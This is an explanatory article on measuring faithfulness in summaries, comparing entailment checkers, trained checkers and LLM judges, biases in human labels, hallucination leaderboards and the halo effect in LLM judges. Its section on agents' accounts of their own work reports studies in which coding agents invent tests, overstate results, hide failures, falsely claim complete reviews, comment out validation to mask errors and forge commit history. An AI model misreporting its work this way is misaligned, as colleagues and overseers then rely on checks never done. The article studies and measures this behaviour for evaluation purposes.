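The strict rule follows from the definition, since one unsupported claim makes a summary unfaithful. The average shows how much of the summary is supported, but an agent could raise it to 0.90 by padding the summary with four trivial true claims. The invented refund request would still be there, and a colleague who believed the request was real might pay the customer a second time.

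A drawback of the strict rule is that long summaries fail more often. If an agent gets each claim right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 89% of its six-claim summaries will be faithful but only 67% of its twenty-claim summaries. The checker's mistakes also accumulate, so one that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would fail about 26% of perfectly faithful six-claim summaries. It therefore helps to report the number of unsupported claims and quote them, so that a person can check whether they are really unsupported and how much they matter.

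Splitting can also produce claims that can't be checked on their own, such as "It now works", which needs "it" replaced with "the import". In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 either rewrite claims to stand alone or break them into smaller facts before ten checkers judged them. Neither step changed any checker's average score by more than 0.6 points out of 100. The benchmarks already paired each document with a claim, so there may have been little left to split. Splitting a whole case summary still shows which sentence to correct.

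The checker also has to find the right passage. A careless checker could mistake the 20-dollar credit in the record for evidence that the customer asked for a refund, when it only shows what the agent did.

### Three ways to decide support

Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Evaluators mostly use one of three kinds of program to decide this.

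An entailment classifier is a small language model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the first implies the second. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that evaluators check a summary by using the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts worked poorly because researchers had trained the classifiers on standard collections of text pairs that didn't resemble summaries and their sources. Later systems reduced the mismatch by comparing individual sentences.

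Small checkers are instead trained on documents and claims, often written by a larger model. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 35,000 such examples. Si and colleagues' checker, FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts. They had a larger model write explanations for existing examples and discarded those with wrong verdicts or unhelpful explanations. They then trained FaithLens further by rewarding it for correct verdicts and for explanations that enabled a weaker model to reach the same verdicts.

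An LLM judge needs only instructions to check a summary against its source. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and its summary. They asked each model to give a reason for its verdict and quote exactly the first part of the summary that the article didn't support. The summary failed if the model quoted anything. The quotation lets a person check the verdict quickly.

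The table shows some of Si and colleagues' results on 12 sets of documents and claims. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, multiplied by 100. The third column covers HoVer, a set of claims that require combining several facts.

| Checker | Average of 12 sets | HoVer | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (trained, 0.36 billion parameters) | 75.6 | 73.3 | Not given |
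| MiniCheck (trained, 7 billion) | 80.7 | 74.9 | Not given |
| FaithLens (trained, 8 billion) | 86.4 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 76.1 | 73.6 | $7.30 |
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 83.0 | 82.6 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 (LLM judge) | 86.1 | 82.9 | $15.30 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 scored within 0.3 points of each other, which is too close to rank them, especially since the developers of FaithLens ran the test. But a small checker that matches a large model at under 1% of the cost is useful to a company that wants to check every summary its agent writes. Reasoning before the verdict also helps. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 with its reasoning mode on and 76.8 with it off.

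### Where checkers fail

Checkers have trouble when the evidence for a claim is spread over several passages. For example, the claim that the agent's test archive was smaller than the new limit depends on two lines of the record, one giving 60 MB for the archive and the other 200 MB for the limit. A classifier that compares the claim with one sentence at a time will find no support for it. The HoVer column shows the same difficulty, with AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o all below 75. The stronger checkers reach about 83, which still leaves many errors.

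Numbers are difficult for a different reason. "Tested with a 180 MB archive" and "tested with a 60 MB archive" are nearly the same sentence, and a model that responds to overall similarity may accept one as support for the other. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, compared automatic scores with people's ratings of numerical faithfulness. AlignScore had a correlation of −0.12 with the ratings, so it was no help. The paper's own score, which extracts the numbers and compares them by rule, reached only 0.08.

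Rules for numbers also have gaps. To allow for rounding, Katwe and colleagues accept any figure within 5% of one in the source. They consider what a number refers to only when several figures match. If the agent claimed to have tested a 200 MB archive, the rule would probably match that figure to the 200 MB limit and accept it. The rule also can't check words such as "doubled".

Long sources are a weakness mostly because researchers have done little testing on them. The news articles in Atasoy and colleagues' study average 359 and 383 words, and the middle half of FaithBench's passages range from 106 to 380 words. An agent's record, with its code and tool results, can be a hundred times as long. A checker's accuracy on short news articles is weak evidence that it would find the one line about the 60 MB archive or notice that the record contains no confirmation from the customer.

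A checker sometimes flags a false claim that has already been corrected. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a model that estimates the probability that another system has failed. In one conversation, a chatbot accepted an invented report as part of its source, then corrected the mistake in its final reply. Jev still put the probability of an error at 0.61 to 0.78. The paper attributes this to the wording of the question, which covered every turn and therefore included the earlier mistake. Evaluators who want a verdict on the final summary should ask only about that summary.

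### Human labels that behave like averages

Developers test these checkers against people's verdicts, assuming that people apply the strict rule. But a reader who finds five of six claims correct may well call the summary faithful. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether the labels in well-known benchmarks reflect this habit.

Most benchmarks record one human verdict per summary, so the researchers had to infer how people had reached it. They had five open models judge each sentence separately, then combined the sentence verdicts for each summary in two ways. With s_i equal to 1 if sentence i is supported and 0 if not, and M sentences in the summary:

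strict score = min(s_1, …, s_M)

average score = (s_1 + … + s_M) / M

The average score correlated better with people's verdicts than the strict score did in 16 of the 20 comparisons. If people followed the strict rule, the strict score should correlate better. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had approved although all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, an annotator checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

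| Benchmark | Judges whose average fits people better | Approved summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

An inaccurate judge could produce the same pattern of correlations without any bias in the people. Suppose people apply the strict rule perfectly to three-sentence summaries in which 90% of sentences are supported. With a flawless judge, the strict score has a correlation of 1 with their verdicts and the average has 0.95. If the judge gets 15% of sentences wrong, the correlations drop to 0.46 and 0.48. The average is then slightly closer to the verdicts, even though people used the strict rule, because a single wrong sentence verdict can overturn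 a strict score but only shifts an average.

Zhang and colleagues worked out how inaccurate a judge could be before the comparison became misleading, then had a person label 492 sentences to measure each judge's errors. The limit was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, any judge better than guessing was accurate enough. All five judges stayed within the limits. However, the calculation assumes that a judge is equally likely to miss an error and to raise a false alarm, and that its mistakes on different sentences are unrelated. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for real judges.

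The manual review is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those assumptions. Reviewers confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as errors, in summaries that the benchmarks label faithful. The sample is small, and some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were leftover web-page text, which is unsupported but wouldn't mislead a support team.

It is unclear how common the bias is. None of the correlations exceeded 0.47, so neither rule describes the human verdicts well. The two rules scored nearly the same on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, but the labels could still be biased. In the researchers' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from people who averaged.

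Asking people about one sentence at a time may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two benchmarks where people had labelled each sentence, and split the sentences into smaller claims. The average again fitted better for every judge on both benchmarks. Only half of the sentence "Customer wrote twice and asked for a refund" is true, and a hurried reader could pass it.

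### Ranking detectors by agreement with people

Suppose a person skims the six-claim summary and marks it faithful. The benchmark then counts a detector as correct if it scores the summary 0.83 and passes anything above 0.5, but counts a detector as wrong if it correctly flags the invented refund request. Over many summaries like this one, the detector that misses invented claims will rank higher.

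Atasoy and colleagues found signs of this when they rechecked two benchmarks. They collected summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human label didn't all agree, and two people reviewed 141 of them. Both models had reported an error in 44 summaries labeled faithful, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 43. Both models had judged 40 summaries faithful that were labeled unfaithful, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 27.

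One of the two benchmarks, SummEval, labels a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. This rule is strict, but a summary with errors can still pass if all three experts miss them.

The figure of 43 out of 44 probably overstates how often the models were right. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons and quotations before deciding. A reader given a plausible explanation can recognize an error she would have missed, but she can also accept one that isn't there. A fairer review would have hidden the source of each verdict.

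With the corrected labels, the gap between the two models on SummEval shrank from 1.8 percentage points to about 0.3, a figure partly extrapolated from the reviewed cases. Small differences on the original labels are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another. A team choosing a detector for its agent should have people label individual claims in some of its own summaries, then measure how many unsupported claims each detector catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags.

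### What FaithBench showed in 2024

FaithBench became known for reporting that the best detectors were barely better than chance. Bao and colleagues ran five popular detectors on summaries by ten models and kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, marked each unsupported part and explained why. They worked alone at first, when their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and then discussed their differences. After removing confusing passages, the researchers had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

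The detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%.

These figures and the error rates for the ten models apply only to hard cases. The researchers chose summaries that the detectors disagreed about, and at least one detector must be wrong about each of these, so low scores for those detectors were guaranteed. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of harmful errors at 39%, but that isn't an estimate of how often its summaries of ordinary documents contain one. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly useful as a warning that detectors that agree on easy cases can still fail on difficult ones.

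### Detectors and error rates in 2026

Newer detectors do much better on broader collections, though they are far from perfect. Atasoy and colleagues' two judges matched the original labels on 86% to 89% of summaries. The wording of a rubric can matter about as much as the choice of model. *Just Ask Jev* reports how often its detector rates an unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a faithful one, and guessing would give 0.5. The median over its six tests was 0.82 with a general question and 0.87 with questions written for the task. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, the tailored question raised the figure from 0.79 to 0.88.

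Error rates for summarisers are harder to establish because they depend on both the documents and the detector. The best-known source is a public leaderboard run since 2023 by Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. A model summarises each article in a fixed collection, and Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

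In late 2025, Vectara replaced the collection because the leading models' scores on the old articles had become too close to tell the models apart. The new collection has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the subjects include law, medicine and finance. About half are technically difficult texts, such as a passage from a chip manual.

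Error rates rose sharply on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model and Google's newest at the time, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The company doesn't explain why strong reasoning models did worse. One possible reason is that Vectara's instructions forbid any inference, so a model that draws a sensible conclusion from an article breaks them.

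Vectara leaves refusals out of the error rate, so a model could improve its score by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its top 25 list includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

The ranking depends on the detector's accuracy, and outsiders can't easily check the ranking because the articles are secret. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the detector, which it sells. A version called HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7% on FaithBench's hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara's own researchers, cites the limits of existing detectors and introduces an alternative called FaithJudge. This is an LLM judge that is shown examples of errors that people have marked. The new main leaderboard still uses the company's detector, though. When a model's rate is as low as 3.3%, a few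 false alarms per hundred summaries could account for most of it.

FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates for selected models ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o had a rate of 15.9%, far below its 39% on FaithBench. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which documents and detector were used. The models on both leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier, so neither leaderboard gives a rate for current agents.

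More recent evidence suggests that models still make more of these errors than people do. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, people rated summaries without knowing who had written them. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher than those by the five models on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than people on coherence. The datasets include very long documents and legal texts in 24 languages, so the gap may differ for a short case summary in English.

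### Scores for different kinds of error

A single faithfulness score doesn't show whether an agent tends to invent people, events or amounts. The Composite Hallucination Index, which Katwe and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to separate these. It compares three things in the summary with the source and with a human-written reference summary: names, relations (who did what to whom) and quantities. It then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low:

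CHI = 3 / (1/names + 1/relations + 1/quantities)

In the researchers' example, a source reports that revenue grew by 12%, but the summary gives 18%. The summary scores 0.92 for names, 0.89 for relations and 0.36 for quantities, for a total of about 0.6. Without the quantities score, the total would be 0.90. On the ticket, the false 180 MB is a quantity error. The invented confirmation adds no new name or number, so only the relations score could reveal it.

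The idea is sensible, but the index is not yet a reliable measure of faithfulness. The researchers' main result is a correlation of 0.66 between the index and people's overall ratings across 16 summarisation systems. Those ratings are an average of scores for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. The index's correlation with consistency alone, the rating that corresponds to faithfulness, was only 0.25. The relations score on its own reached 0.51. For individual summaries, the index had a correlation of 0.08 with consistency, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck.

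The worked example also has a score of 0.92 for names and quantities, which the published formula cannot produce. The formula divides two exponential terms by the sum of five, and each exponent lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible result is 2e / (2e + 3), or about 0.64.

Matching names literally causes further errors. In a medical example, the index scored a summary with invented conditions higher (0.34) than an accurate one that used synonyms such as "heart attack" (0.30). Adding a medical dictionary nearly closed the gap, but the summary with invented conditions still scored higher. A support team would probably find it simpler to have an LLM judge label each unsupported claim as a wrong name, event or number.

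### What a faithful summary can leave out

A faithfulness check covers only what the summary says, so it can't catch omissions. "Customer wrote twice" is faithful to the ticket but useless to the colleague who takes over the case. Even an empty summary passes the strict rule, since it contains no unsupported claim, so an agent penalized for errors could learn to write very little.

In a banking example from Katwe and colleagues, the source reports revenue of 42.4 billion dollars, net interest income of 22.9 billion and 1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of recession fears. The summary gives only the first two figures. MiniCheck gives it a perfect score because the source supports both sentences, but an investor reading it would miss the warning. The researchers call this a serious failure of faithfulness, but by the definition used here it is a failure of coverage and needs a separate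 score.

The paper's own index barely changes when a summary omits a figure. If the source and the reference summary contain the same four figures and the agent's summary leaves one out, the published formula lowers the quantities score only from about 0.50 to 0.49. The index also needs a human-written reference summary, which nobody will have for a new support ticket.

A more practical measure is the share of required points that a case summary covers. For the ticket, those points could be the complaint, the size at which the import failed, the change to the code, the new limit and the credit. A summary that mentions only the complaint and the credit covers two of the five and scores 0.4, though it may still be completely faithful. Support managers can list the required points once for each type of case, and a judge can check each summary against the list with yes-or-no questions.

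Some omissions do make a summary misleading. "Customer reports that invoice import fails" leaves out the 50 MB, and a colleague could conclude that no imports work at all. Each word has some support in her messages, so a claim-by-claim checker may pass the sentence. To catch this, a rubric can include a check that the summary keeps the conditions attached to a claim, such as a size, a date or a "sometimes". The same check is useful for the agent's statements about its own work, where the source is the log of its actions rather than the customer's messages.

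## Checking an agent's account of its own work

When an agent summarises its own work, the source material is the transcript and the outcome, and the agent stands to benefit from a favourable account. A grader who reads only the summary will give more credit for a claim of success than for an admitted gap. Colleagues also rely on the summary, so if the agent reports a test with a large archive, they will probably not run one themselves.

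### Matching claims to the record

The check has four steps:

1. Collect every statement about what the agent did, what works and what it verified. The grading instructions in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* cover commit messages and documentation as well as the agent's messages to the user.
2. For each statement, find the tool call that would have done the work, or inspect the system it should have changed.
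3. Compare the details, including which file or version the evidence concerns and under what conditions.
4. Mark the statement confirmed, contradicted or uncheckable.

Suppose the agent on the ticket had written "I tested the import with a 200 MB archive" and had also mentioned a rollout.

| Statement | Where to look | What is there | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I raised the limit to 200 MB" | The code change | A limit of 200 MB | Confirmed |
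| "I credited 20 dollars" | The billing system | The credit | Confirmed |
| "I tested the import with a 200 MB archive" | The test commands and the size of each archive | One test, with 60 MB | Contradicted |
| "The customer confirmed that the import now works" | The inbox | No message after the reply | Contradicted |
| "All customers now have the new version" | The deployment log | The evaluators have no copy of it | Uncheckable |

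To confirm the test, the grader has to find a command that imports an archive and then read the size of that archive. Finding "200 MB" in the transcript isn't enough, because the figure there is the new limit.

If a test is missing from the transcript, that contradicts the agent's claim only if the transcript is complete. Some agents pass parts of a job to subagents, and their software stores the subagents' tool calls separately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, collected these records before deciding that an agent hadn't read a file. Without those records, a grader couldn't check the 200 MB claim. If the grader saw only a subagent's report and not its tool calls, the main agent could repeat a false claim from that report and still pass.

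Graders must decide how much to infer from the record of an agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent reported that installing packages had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The file wasn't there beforehand, the installation succeeded, and such installations normally create it. The researchers accepted the claim, but their automatic detector rejected it because the agent had never looked for the file afterwards. If the folder still exists, graders can check whether it contains the file.

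### Four kinds of misreport

The evidence needed to expose a misreport depends on what is wrong with the report. The last two examples in the table are more variations on the ticket.

| Misreport | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented action | "I tested the import with a 200 MB archive" | The full list of tool calls |
| Overstated result | "Archives up to 200 MB now import correctly", after one test with 60 MB | The conditions of the test |
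| Concealed failure | "All tests pass", after one ended in an error | The output of the test command |
| Silent omission | The agent skips the service's existing tests and doesn't mention it | The instructions, compared with the tool calls |

An agent can report a test it never ran, even when it has run many others. *AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build and improve other agents, then compares their final reports with the record of their work. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version the agent had run.

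Overstatement is harder to spot because the work behind it is real. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the healthy result came from an older version.

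Sometimes a failure is missing from both the agent's summary and the transcript. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The filtered line shows only that the checker ran, so a grader would have to rerun the checker to learn the result.

### How often agents misreport their work

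Two independent studies from 2026 found misreports in more than a third of cases, although they counted different things.

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection, one per session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding record, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support, but not merely because a test was missing. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those reports had more than one. Claims they couldn't resolve were not counted as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, and company projects may differ.

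Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A program counted a file as opened if the agent's tool results included at least one line found only in that file, and an LLM judge compared this count with the agent's report.

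In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the unopened files in 213, and admitted to them in 152. False claims occurred in 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of the incomplete ones. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
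|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims of the 12 models, but it ties for eighth when silent omissions are also counted. A grader that checks only the claims in a report would miss those omissions, just as a check for unsupported claims misses facts left out of a case summary.

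The false claims also hid problems in the files. The researchers had planted one to four problems in each set. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thoroughness, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. A short job like the ticket may produce fewer false claims.

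Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's card for those two models, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 4.6% figure is second-hand and far below the 39% of review runs in which Claude Fable 5 made a false claim. Both figures could be right because the tests differ, but a low rate on a developer's own test is weak evidence about long reviews.

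Smyth and colleagues also cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it found, not of all self-reports. The study identified these episodes from developers' objections, so it leaves out misreports that nobody noticed.

### How well a judge can do the checking

Yang and colleagues tested two automatic checkers on 2,356 claims from 409 of their sampled reports. Both used GPT-6 Astra and could read the record up to the report. The first was asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The second, called FaithDetector, also had a list of patterns to check, such as a result from another version of the code. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

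In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simpler checker didn't. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its accuracy may be lower on reports that other people labelled.

### Explanations that contradict the code

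An agent also explains how its code works, and these explanations can be wrong even if every action it reports took place. On the ticket, the agent might write that the new function "still checks every path". A reviewer could confirm from the transcript that the agent wrote the function, but would have to read the code to see that the check is missing.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 user-reported safety failures, which they sorted into overlapping categories. In 34 of the failures (6.2%), an explanation contradicted the code or misdescribed what the agent had done. One agent excused a skipped step by saying that it had relied on "visual scanning", which it could not do.

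In 13 incidents (2.4%), the agent masked an error instead of fixing it. One agent removed a type error by commenting out the validation code that caused it and leaving a note to finish the work later. After a repair like this, the agent can truthfully report that the error is gone, and perhaps also that all tests pass. If the ticket's import function caught every error and reported success, a damaged archive would seem to import correctly even though no invoices arrived. A grader can catch this by looking for disabled checks and altered tests in the code change, then running the original tests and checking whether the invoices exist.

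Other labels were more common. Agents claimed without evidence to have done work in 86 incidents and forged evidence, such as a false history of code changes, in 53. In another 50, they presented unsafe or unverified work as sound. One of these agents called its code ready for production although it contained 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities.

The study includes only failures that users noticed and reported, so none of these figures is a rate per task. It probably undercounts masked errors, since a user who sees no error has little reason to complain.

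### Error or dishonesty

Al Hasan and Biswas call a false claim of work "deception", but they use the word for a pattern in the output and don't infer intent. The agent might have lost track of a long run. If so, it should understate its work as well as overstate it, sometimes reporting a smaller test than it ran. A dishonest agent's errors would mostly be in its favour, and it would have some internal representation of the truth.

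In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that the record contradicted had claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. This one-sided pattern is evidence against random slips, but a report that admits failure also makes fewer claims that could turn out false. In one ambiguous case among the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although one had scored 36 and 22. That mistake looks like an ordinary slip, but the same report left out four declines in performance that the agent had recorded.

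Training could also produce one-sided errors without any intent to mislead. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may have taught the model to write convincing reports by rewarding them without checking the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so it never learned to distinguish finishing a job from saying it had finished. They recount that in 2025 OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, although nobody knows what the rate would have been without that training.

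An agent's confession is weak evidence. After one of the GitHub incidents, an agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake. That confession is also generated text and may only repeat the user's accusation.

Experiments could separate the explanations better. Evaluators could stop the agent just before it writes its summary and ask neutrally how large the test archive was. If the agent answered 60 MB and then wrote 200 MB, lost information could not explain the false claim. In half of the runs, evaluators could also promise full credit for an honest partial report. If false claims fell sharply in those runs, that would suggest that the claims depend on what the agent expects graders to reward.

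Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. For its Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. In one test, the model described an image in detail although it had received only a placeholder. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication, but nothing in the answer suggested that it was made up. In another test, the model was supposed to search a knowledge base thoroughly for a survey, but it made one tool call and declared that no relevant papers existed. The descriptions mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, although 2.43 million tokens remained, which looks more like a mistake than a lie. Anthropic cautions that the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and that a description shows an association in the model, not that the model acted on it.

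The current evidence therefore makes random slips an unlikely explanation for most misreports, but it doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

### Scoring reports without judging intent

Evaluators can score misreports without knowing whether the agent lied or lost track of its work. In both cases, a colleague who relies on a test that was never run is equally misled, and evaluators can catch the false claim by comparing it with the record. The cause matters more when developers try to fix the problem. Better access to the record should help an agent that loses track, but it may not help one that has learned to claim success. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it.

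The score should also not reward an agent for leaving information out. Yang and colleagues propose grading three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. For the ticket, the accurate report would be "I tested the import with a 60 MB archive, but not at the new 200 MB limit." It should score higher than both the claim of a 200 MB test and a summary that mentions no test.

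## When one judge scores several qualities

A team can save effort by giving one LLM judge the whole ticket and asking it to score tone, code security and faithfulness together. The judge then reads the apology to the customer before it scores the summary. If the apology makes the agent seem careful, the judge may score the summary too high.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) found this pattern in ratings of army officers. The raters scored physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the scores rose and fell together. Averaged over three of the raters, ratings of physique correlated 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". Physique is a poor guide to character, and real correlations between such different qualities would probably vary more.

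Saal (1980) describes halo as a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which raises the correlations between supposedly different dimensions. On the ticket, a judge impressed by the apology might accept "The customer confirmed that the import now works" without searching the inbox. A rude reply could make the judge doubt true statements.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists tone bias, in which a judge mistakes polite or emotional wording for quality, among the known faults of LLM judges. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) add that LLM judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

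Vague rubrics make it easier for a judge to mix one quality into the score for another. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers asked LLM judges to score fluency on the SummEval benchmark. One gave no definition, another used a new one, and the third used the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A judge given no definition has to supply one, which may include correctness.

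### Telling halo from real correlation

Scores for two qualities can also correlate because the qualities themselves are correlated, as they would be if careful agents wrote both better replies and better summaries. Psychologists call this true halo, and they call correlation caused by the rater's error illusory halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that researchers had not managed to separate the two, and proposed that applied studies stop using measures of halo as results.

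Raters can also make qualities look less related than they are. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies in which the true correlation was higher than the correlation in the ratings. A low correlation between tone and faithfulness scores therefore does not prove that the judge scores the two independently.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, tries to remove the real correlation with a statistical model. The method has three steps:

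1. Predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score and put the remainder, called the residual, on a common scale.
3. For each judge, calculate the correlation between the residuals for every pair of criteria, and average these correlations.

For example, the model might predict a 3 for both tone and faithfulness on one ticket where the judge gives two 4s, and a 4 for both on another ticket where the judge gives two 3s. Both residuals are +1 on the first ticket and −1 on the second. If the two residuals keep moving together over many tickets, the judge's general impression is probably affecting both scores.

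In the audit, 12 judges scored Brazilian exam essays on five criteria. The raw correlations between criteria averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, but the residual correlations averaged only 0.15 to 0.49. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect real links between the criteria. The model gives each essay a single overall quality, so if grammar and vocabulary are more closely linked than the other criteria, that link stays in the residuals and looks like halo.

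### Essay judges and human raters

The audit's initial comparison, which suggested that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, used different essays for the two groups. The judges' average residual correlation was 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, while the human average was 0.15 on essays written in English and scored on different criteria.

The judges then scored two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed.

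| Essay set | Two human raters | Range of judges | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The audit's author added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

The human raters' residual correlations also changed, although their scores had not. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model used only the human scores, and rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also used the judges' scores. This is probably because the model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's scores. With 11 judges and two human raters, the estimate mostly reflects the judges, so a human rater who likes an essay more than the judges do will have positive residuals on every criterion. This could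 make the human raters appear more prone to halo than the judges, so even the second comparison may be unfair.

Halo figures from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same material, criteria and group of raters. A judge with a published figure of 0.2 may show more halo on support tickets than one with a figure of 0.4.

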